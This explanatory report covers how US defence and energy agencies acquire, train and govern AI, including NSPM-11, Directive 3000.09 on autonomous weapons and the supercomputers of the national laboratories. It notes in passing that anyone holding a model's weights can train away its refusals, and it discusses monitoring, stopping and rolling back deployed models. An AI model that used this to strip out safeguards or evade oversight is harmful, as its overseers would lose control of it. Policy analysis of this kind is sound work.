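# How militaries and national laboratories develop powerful AI, and how national security goals shape it

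## Who develops AI for the state, and the ways they do it

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and government laboratories use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations, write software, steer aircraft and study nuclear weapons. Some systems are small programs for a single job, while others are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so a state that wants one for secret work must build its own, use one that a company has published, or make an agreement with a company. The United States has the best-documented programmes.

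### The American institutions

The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) treats the new name as secondary, and only an act of Congress could make it the legal one. The department's central office for AI is the Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, which the department formed in late 2021 from several older bodies. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* lists the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center among them, along with the Maven programme, which began with software for picking out objects in drone video.

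In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the change marks no technical milestone. Most documents about the office still use the older name.

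The CDAO mainly buys and adapts AI. Its *Organization* page describes its approach as "rapidly harnessing advanced private sector AI" and fitting the results to defence. The company Palantir built the CDAO's best-known system, the Maven Smart System, which merges sensor and intelligence data for commanders.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, runs no laboratories. Its programme managers choose risky research problems and pay universities and companies to work on them, on a budget that DARPA puts at $4.122 billion for fiscal 2024. The army, navy and air force also have their own research arms, including the Army Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Army Research Laboratory designed COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts courses of action for a battle staff. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape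 Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, it could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, though that claim doesn't address whether the plans are good.

The National Security Agency, also part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. Little about its models is public.

Another ministry, the Department of Energy, is responsible for US nuclear warheads through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The department owns 17 national laboratories, most of which are run by contractors. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the warheads. These laboratories have large supercomputers and scientists used to programming them, which most of the armed forces lack. They also work with companies. The department lists Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA,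 OpenAI and xAI among its partners for the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and security.

These bodies have coordinated poorly. DefenseScoop described the military services' separate approaches to generative AI as fragmented, with disputes over data ownership and purchasing. The department has since put the CDAO, DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms, under one under secretary, Emil Michael. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* sets out this reform.

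### Weights, training and secrecy

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Given some text, the program calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model, while everyone else has to send questions to someone who runs it.

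Pretraining sets a model's weights, which start out as random numbers. The model predicts the next token in a passage from a huge collection of text, and the training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is zero if the model was certain of the right token and about 4.6 if it gave that token one chance in a hundred. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes leading models that trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. Continued pretraining resumes the procedure on new material, such as a laboratory's technical reports.

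Fine-tuning is much smaller in scale. The developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants and trains the finished model on them. Most refusals, where a model declines to carry out a request, come from this stage. Because training creates these refusals, someone who has the model's weights can remove them with further training.

News reports use "trained" more loosely. The US Army is building VictorBot, a chatbot for soldiers, and Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) describes it as trained on internal information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. That could mean fine-tuning, or it could mean that the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the soldier's question, which doesn't change the model's weights.

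Anyone may download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, though some licences limit the uses. Developers usually release little else. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, 80 were released without their training code, and few developers describe in detail the text they trained on. An army that downloads such a model can inspect all of its weights and still not know what it was trained on.

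US rules classify information by the harm that disclosing it could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Facts about the design of nuclear weapons fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, with its own clearances. Officials also may not freely circulate controlled unclassified information, which ranks below Confidential. A computer system approved at Impact Level 5 may hold controlled unclassified information, and Secret material needs Level 6. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so a company cannot monitor or update a model there as it would on its own servers.

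To see classified information, a person needs both the right clearance level and a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. An analyst of North Korean missiles isn't entitled to read a file about agents in Moscow, even if both subjects are classified Top Secret. This rule is fairly easy to enforce when files are kept in locked cabinets, but hard to enforce with an AI model, because anyone who can question a model trained on both files may be able to extract information from either.

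### Four ways to get a model

A state can train a model from scratch, retrain an open-weight one, commission a special version from a company, or buy access to the commercial product. Who controls the model depends on which option the state chooses.

| Way | Who holds the weights | Who chose the training data | Who can change the model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from nothing | The state or its contractor | The state | The state |
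| Retrain an open-weight model | The state has its own copy; anyone can have the original | The original developer, then the state for the added training | The state, within the licence |
| Commission a special version | Usually the company, sometimes with a copy on a classified network | The company, partly to the state's wishes | Usually the company, under the contract |
| Buy access | The company or its cloud provider | The company | The company |

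Training a model from scratch gives the state the most control but costs the most. The state has to find the chips, data and engineers for a model that companies may overtake within months. National laboratories train scientific models this way, but there appears to be no public American example of a frontier language model trained this way by the state.

Starting from open weights is far cheaper. CamoGPT, a chatbot that the Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping in 2024, had a team of eight, five of them contractors. Aidan Doyle, one of the team's data engineers, said in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, "Our team does not train LLMs; we simply host published, open-source models", and named Meta, Google and Mistral as the suppliers. Doyle wanted an Army-specific model, which he expected to handle acronyms and doctrine better. But a state that starts from open weights gets only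 what companies choose to publish, and an adversary can download the same original model and search it for weaknesses.

When a government commissions a version of a model, the company trains it and delivers a model that has more knowledge of the government's work or refuses fewer of its requests. One example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national security customers. Even if the weights are held in a data centre approved for classified information, the agency using them may not control the model, because it may lack the right to retrain it or staff who know how.

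The quickest way is to buy access to commercial models. The CDAO offers defence staff models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok through a portal called GenAI.mil. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses, then checked which could be built with Microsoft's ordinary cloud services. Summarising and drafting needed little more than those services. They also found "severe concern" about access to the service and operations security, and cited others who hold that armed forces must develop their own models to adopt the technology at all.

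The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Johansson and Riihonen's hands-on trials used a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report, and a rented model is good enough for that kind of work. The trials offer much less support for renting a model that a headquarters needs during a war, when the connection may fail and the questions are secret.

### From state money to company leadership

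The state's dependence on companies is fairly recent. For decades after about 1960, the Department of Defense spent more on advanced computing research than any other American funder, as Salisbury (2020) recounts in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office paid for early work on language processing and chess programs. The results were good in small artificial settings but did not carry over to real ones. For example, a program that could move toy blocks around a table could not help move cargo in a freight yard.

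In 1983 DARPA tried to advance the whole field of AI at once. Japan had announced its own AI programme the year before, and the Reagan administration was willing to spend. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for what became known as the Strategic Computing Initiative, bases its military case partly on an account of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, the other side sent in planes in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing near the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home had to write and test a fix and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could handle such surprises by themselves.

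The plan called for computers that could see, understand speech and reason with the knowledge of human experts, and for three applications to demonstrate these abilities. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, these were a driverless vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, beginning with $50 million in 1984.

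DARPA's leaders disagreed about how military goals should steer research under the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to choose the applications first and develop the technology they required. Cooper got his way because Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. The programme's systems then generalised badly, as earlier AI had. A vision system for steering a vehicle, for example, could not be adapted to factory work. AI in the 1980s generalised badly whoever funded it, so the problem can't simply be blamed on Cooper's narrow applications.

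Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted that general AI systems were feasible and narrowed the aims. Budget cuts followed. By 1990 the AI goals had disappeared, and by 1993 DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the project. Salisbury calls the record on AI mixed "at best": speech recognition and language understanding came into military and commercial use, but the project never produced a general-purpose expert system or general machine vision. That assessment seems fair for a project that promised machine intelligence on a timetable, though the project looks rather better if judged simply as research funding.

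Even when the state's role in AI was greatest, it did not build the systems itself. DARPA's policy was for industry to build the applications, drawing on university research. Who pays for the work and who chooses the problems have since changed. DARPA later funded a software assistant that could learn and a race for driverless vehicles, and companies brought both ideas to market, Apple with Siri and Google with its self-driving cars. In the 2010s, neural networks trained on graphics chips began to outperform other methods, and it was companies that had the chips, data and income to keep building larger ones.

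Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's latest count. Industry and academia together produced five, academia alone one, and "other" developers two. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The count has no category for governments. Its figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so they do not cover every model and would miss one that a state trained in secret. Still, a secret frontier model would need chips and specialists in numbers that are hard to hide, so the figures are probably about right for the most advanced models.

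DARPA has adjusted to its smaller role. In May 2026 it restored its AI office's old name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, which DARPA (2026) presents as honouring a legacy. A month later it announced a forum to connect frontier companies with university researchers and with the needs of the intelligence agencies (DARPA, *AI Forge*).

### Where state and company differ

State and commercial developers can differ in their goals, funding, chips, data, users, testing and disclosure, and in who controls the model after delivery. For example, a company needs customers, but sales don't measure the stated aim of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is "decision advantage" over an enemy.

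The Department of Defense asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, but that covers drones, ships and ground vehicles. MeriTalk puts the part specifically for AI and automation at $200 million. The department is looking to private investors for computing power. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of tapping "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

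The state has data that companies cannot collect from the internet. The CDAO's data work draws on 800 sources and reaches about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Those users have known jobs, and the users of secret systems have clearances, whereas almost anyone with an account can use a commercial chatbot.

A company largely decides for itself when a model is ready, but a government system needs formal approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a given network. In the same speech, Hegseth listed delays in that approval and in testing among the barriers the department would now treat as "operational risks".

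Companies and the state both disclose little. Several leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data, and Vincent found that the renamed Super Intelligence Office had cut the list of officials on its website to two.

The interests of the state and its supplier conflict most directly over control of a model after delivery. An ordinary customer accepts whatever version the company is running that day. A defence ministry wants to be sure that no supplier can alter or withdraw a model during an operation, while the supplier may want a say in which operations it is used for.

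## How national security goals become technical requirements

A defence ministry that fears losing access to a supplier's model can address that risk in a contract, a purchasing criterion or a test, and engineers then have to build something that meets it. Two American orders from 2026 turn broad goals into requirements in this way. The Department of War (2026) issued the first, a six-page AI strategy memo from Defence Secretary Hegseth, on January 9. President Donald Trump signed the second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on June 5. It also covers the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy.

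### The strategy memo and NSPM-11

Hegseth's memo treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who reports progress monthly and had six months to show users a first result. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. Project Grant, the vaguest of the seven, is meant to shift deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". The GenAI.mil portal is meant to reach all three million staff at every classification level, and Enterprise Agents brings agents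 into office work.

NSPM-11 has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must get frontier models to their staff without delay. Under adaptation, they should start from commercial or open-source AI, and may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Assurance covers testing and control. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that agencies will turn the pillars into contract terms.

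The assurance pillar requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. An agency might steer a language model through fine-tuning or standing instructions. To control it, the agency would need logs, people to read them, and a way to stop the model or return to an earlier version. The definitions include no thresholds, so the standard depends on test methods that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had 120 days to submit.

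### Five goals and their requirements

| Goal | What the state requires | What a consumer product needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over a rival | New models within 30 days of public release, on classified networks too | Updates to the company's own servers, when the company is ready |
| Secrecy | Approved networks, audits, and no outside training on government data | Privacy terms, and often permission to train on users' chats |
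| Use in combat | Reliable operation against an enemy who jams, deceives and adapts | Reliable operation for ordinary users with a good connection |
| Independence from one supplier | Several vendors, none able to disable or alter a system without approval | Freedom to cancel and use a competitor |
| Lawful command | Any lawful use, under a responsible commander who can stop the system | Usage rules that the company writes and enforces |

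The goal of speed produces the most exact requirement. Under Hegseth's memo, the CDAO must work out with vendors how to meet the 30-day limit, and buyers must treat it as a "primary procurement criterion". Companies therefore benefit from packaging their models so that staff can install them quickly on classified networks. Programme managers must also require modular systems with enough documentation for other firms to connect their own components without the main contractor's help.

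The need for secrecy limits which AI services the Pentagon's software developers can use. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, staff may enter non-public code or documents only into approved AI services on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The supplier must guarantee by contract that nobody will use government data or prompts to train outside models, and must let officials audit the service.

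Within the department, though, Hegseth wants data to move more freely. The CDAO may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that denies a CDAO request has seven days to justify the denial to the under secretary for research and engineering. The order shifts much of the burden of justification to the office that refuses from the person requesting the data, who bears it under need-to-know rules.

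To keep the government from depending on any one supplier, NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors. It also requires that no company have the "capability" to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract alone would not remove that capability, because a company forbidden to switch off a model on its own servers could still do so. Only a copy of the weights on machines under government control would remove it, though NSPM-11 accepts "contractual clauses or other means". The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security AI computing sites, which could hold such copies if Congress funds the sites.

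To support lawful command, Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, a demand that was also behind its dispute with Anthropic. Such a clause overrides a supplier's usage policy but doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so an officer authorized to request help with a strike plan may still not get it.

The memo also bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and it gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. Such a benchmark is easy to write for factual questions, such as the range of a missile, but on contested questions whoever writes it has to decide which answer counts as neutral. A developer who trains a model to score well on the benchmark is tuning the model to that judgement.

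### What became of the 2024 prohibitions

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2024. NSM-25 also called for faster adoption, but tied it to protections for human rights, privacy and safety. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), listed nine prohibited uses. Trump rescinded NSM-25 along with its "associated guidance". The public text of NSPM-11 has three specific bans, on censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The framework's list had no equivalent to the ban on ideological bias.

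| Prohibited in 2024 | Does it survive in NSPM-11's public text? |
|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Partly, through the ban on unlawful surveillance |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Free speech only |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion or similar traits | Only through the general duty to obey the law |
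| Inferring people's emotions from their data, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Inferring religion, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone | No |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Only through the general duty to test |
| Making final decisions on immigration status | No |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning | No |
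| Removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons | No |

Removing a prohibition doesn't make a use legal or mean that anyone plans it. Other laws and policies still apply, NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and some of the 2024 bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The rules on nuclear weapons and casualty estimates matter more, because they required specific human checks that a general duty to obey the law may not require.

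The privacy group EPIC objects that nothing has replaced the framework, which also required agencies to assess and test "high-impact" uses before relying on them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) adds that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum can't remove those protections, but its wording may affect whose rights officials check. EPIC wrote four days after the signing, and NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, which could restore some of the framework's requirements.

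The administration argues that NSM-25 slowed the armed forces down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* accuses it of "ideological mandates" and of fostering dependence on single vendors. The framework did add work, including risk assessments, annual inventories and reports on waivers. The charge about vendors is weaker, since NSM-25 directed officials to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete. Some outsiders also welcomed the new memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* highlights its plans for updated policies and more technical staff.

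*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by two former officials now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes less of a break. Michael Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" covers. He wants Congress to write the main limits into law. Doing so would also address part of Horowitz's concern, because a later president could not drop a statute by memorandum, the way Trump dropped NSM-25.

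### Human judgment over weapons

NSM-25 put no significant new restrictions on AI-controlled drones, as Breaking Defense (2024) noted. The memorandum's framework left weapons to be governed by the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which was first issued in 2012.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which may be single objects or a "specific target group" such as one formation of tanks. A type of tank doesn't count as a specific group. A missile that an operator sends against a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous.

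Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by choosing the type of target, the area and the length of the mission. The weapon must be designed to stay within those limits. If it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it must break it off or request an operator's input. Operators need training, a display that distinguishes their actions from the system's, and clear procedures for switching functions off.

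The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". Weapons developers therefore cannot reduce risks by making a system refuse more often, as chatbot developers can for some risks.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Some defences that an operator supervises, such as a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles, are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

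Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

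NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews to follow. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned him that a rapid revision could endanger troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

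Planning for more autonomous weapons has continued. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone work together. It should reach initial capability by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

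### Where the goals collide

Speed conflicts most sharply with testing. A new model has new weights, so its predecessor's good results may not carry over, and 30 days leaves little time to test it. According to the White House, eight AI companies had agreements in May 2026 to put their technology on the department's classified networks. If each released four models a year, testers would have to clear 32 models a year, each within 30 days. They would also have to approve any material change to a system already in use, because of the rule against modification without consent. Access to models before their public release and lighter tests for models that only summarise documents would help.

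Hegseth's memo favours speed. To cut delays in testing and approval, it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, the board could waive Directive 3000.09, because it is departmental policy, not statute. Hegseth's reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He gives no estimate of either risk. The balance surely depends on the use, since an agent that misidentifies a target can get people killed, while a poor summary wastes an officer's time.

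Directive 3000.09 slows changes to a weapon's software by requiring fresh tests of critical safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms can also require a new senior review. But the directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so an agent that recommends targets to a commander may not need senior review, even if the commander nearly always accepts its advice. The 2024 rule on casualty estimates covered some of this work.

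Haste is probably most justified in defending against drones, because a base may be attacked while it waits for its defences to be approved. In a September memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will give interim approval and finish the documentation later.

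NSPM-11 does more for testing than Hegseth's strategy, since it orders standard methods and a test range for national security uses, but staffing is a separate problem. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach those principles had authority to hire ten people, but in February it had filled only three posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the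 rest.

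## Chips, money and staff: what state laboratories have and companies have

A state that wants full control of a model has to train it itself, which takes a very large computer weeks or months. The US Department of Energy owns some of the fastest computers in the world, but it bought most of them to simulate physics, and a computer that is fast at that can be mediocre at training a language model.

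### The state's machines

The weapons laboratories' largest computer is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore. According to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, it has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU). Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) puts its cost at $600 million. El Capitan does classified work for the NNSA, mainly simulations of the nuclear stockpile, and a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified research.

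Los Alamos has a much smaller machine, Venado, with about 2,500 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. The laboratory moved it to a classified network in 2025 to run OpenAI's models. Two larger machines should follow there, Mission for classified work and Vision for open research. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

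The Department of Energy's other two very large supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora, are used for open science. The speeds and power figures below for the three largest machines come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the standard ranking of supercomputers. The speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Speed at 64 bits | Power | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A | 1,809 petaflops | 29.7 MW | Classified |
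| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | 1,353 petaflops | 24.6 MW | Open |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel GPU Max | 1,012 petaflops | 38.7 MW | Open |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Nvidia Grace Hopper | about 99 petaflops | about 1.7 MW | Classified |

The government paid for these four. It shares the cost and use of its newer AI machines with companies. Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, has just over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, and AMD paid part of the cost. In return, AMD gets about half of the machine's time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The second, Discovery, is due in 2028.

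Argonne's plans are far bigger. The department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and a companion called Equinox, with 10,000. In July 2026 Argonne asked industry how to finance a centre of 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the anchor partner. Argonne expects at least $6 billion of private money for the first phase alone, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. Smith doesn't name Solstice, but the size, site and supplier match. If the centre is Solstice, the largest AI computer at a national laboratory will depend on investors who may want a say in its use.

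### Why the rankings mislead

A petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Neither figure means much unless the reader also knows how many bits long the numbers in the calculation are.

A physics simulation typically divides an object into many small cells, calculates what the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell will be a moment later, and then repeats the calculation from the new values. Rounding errors in one step carry over into the next and can grow, so programmers mostly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits.

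Training a language model tolerates much less precise numbers. Each adjustment to the weights is already a rough estimate of the best one, because it comes from a small sample of the text, so a little rounding does little further harm. Developers do most of the multiplication with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers (an 8-bit number holds only one or two digits). They keep a master copy of the weights in a longer format so that rounding doesn't erase very small adjustments. Short numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process many more of them per second.

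Lux has a peak speed of 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Its chips are about 63 times faster at peak at 8 bits than at 64. On the 64-bit benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking, Lux came 14th, with about a sixth of Frontier's speed.

By contrast, China's LineShine, which has led the ranking since June, uses ordinary processors and no GPUs. It ran only 3.6 times faster on a benchmark that allows lower-precision numbers, where it ranked fourth. The main ranking also leaves out most of the largest company clusters because their owners don't submit results. The highest-placed machine from a leading AI company is Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place.

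Weapons laboratories still need fast 64-bit arithmetic, but they are now minor customers of chipmakers that sell mostly to AI companies. *Ride The Wave Build The Future* (2026) describes high-precision hardware as giving way to hardware for the lower precision that AI models use. A laboratory can work with the manufacturer on the design, as Los Alamos did with Nvidia to get processors that move data in and out of memory faster. It can also rewrite its simulations to use lower-precision numbers where the physics allows.

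### How long a frontier training run would take

The time to train a model follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved)

The share is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. The calculations below assume 40% for every machine, which is probably high for 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations in total. It came out in July 2025, and newer models have probably used more. A forum essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest training run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, but this is one writer's inference about models whose developers publish no figures.

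AMD rates each of El Capitan's chips at about 1.96 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, so the whole machine has a peak of 8.7 × 10^19. At 40% of that peak, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 14 million seconds, or 166 days. Using El Capitan's speed from the TOP500 ranking instead would give almost nine years, even with no allowance for lost time.

Epoch AI measures company sites in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) defines one as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of 1.019 million H100s and would need about a week.

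Solstice's speed is harder to work out. Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* attributes this figure to 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. That is 20 petaflops for each of the 110,000 chips, which is Nvidia's 4-bit rating for a Blackwell chip when it can skip half of the multiplications because the numbers are zeros. Ordinary 8-bit training runs at about 5 petaflops per chip at best, a quarter of the advertised speed.

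| Machine | Peak at 8 bits (operations per second) | Days for 5 × 10^26 operations | Days for 1.3 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 2.0 × 10^19 | 723 | 1,881 |
| El Capitan | 8.7 × 10^19 | 166 | 431 |
| Solstice (planned) | 5.0 × 10^20 | 29 | 75 |
| OpenAI's Abilene site | 2.0 × 10^21 | 7 | 19 |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 5 | 13 |

At 16 bits, all the times in the table would double. The company figures assume that a whole site works on one model, but companies usually divide their sites among several jobs. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra at Abilene on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Solstice is planned to have about the same number, so a state-hosted machine of that size could train a model near today's frontier. But companies will have larger sites by the time Solstice opens. Cottier found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled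 every seven months since August 2024.

The NNSA could train a model like Grok 4 on El Capitan in 166 days, but it would have to stop its weapons simulations on the machine during that time. Companies would already have surpassed the model by the time it was finished.

### Electric power

According to a slide about the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's supercomputers total more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) at "low precision" and use only about 230 megawatts. The slide doesn't list the machines, but they can't all be running now, because El Capitan reaches about 87 exaflops at 8 bits and Lux only 40 at 4 bits. Even Nvidia's advertised figure for Solstice and Equinox is just over half of the total, so the department must be counting other planned machines too.

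The 230-megawatt figure then looks too low. When OpenAI's Abilene site added 100,800 Blackwell chips in early November, its estimated power rose by 206 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Solstice would need roughly as much if it used the same version of the chip. Adding the 93 megawatts of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora would bring the total to about 300 megawatts, before counting Mission, Vision or Discovery.

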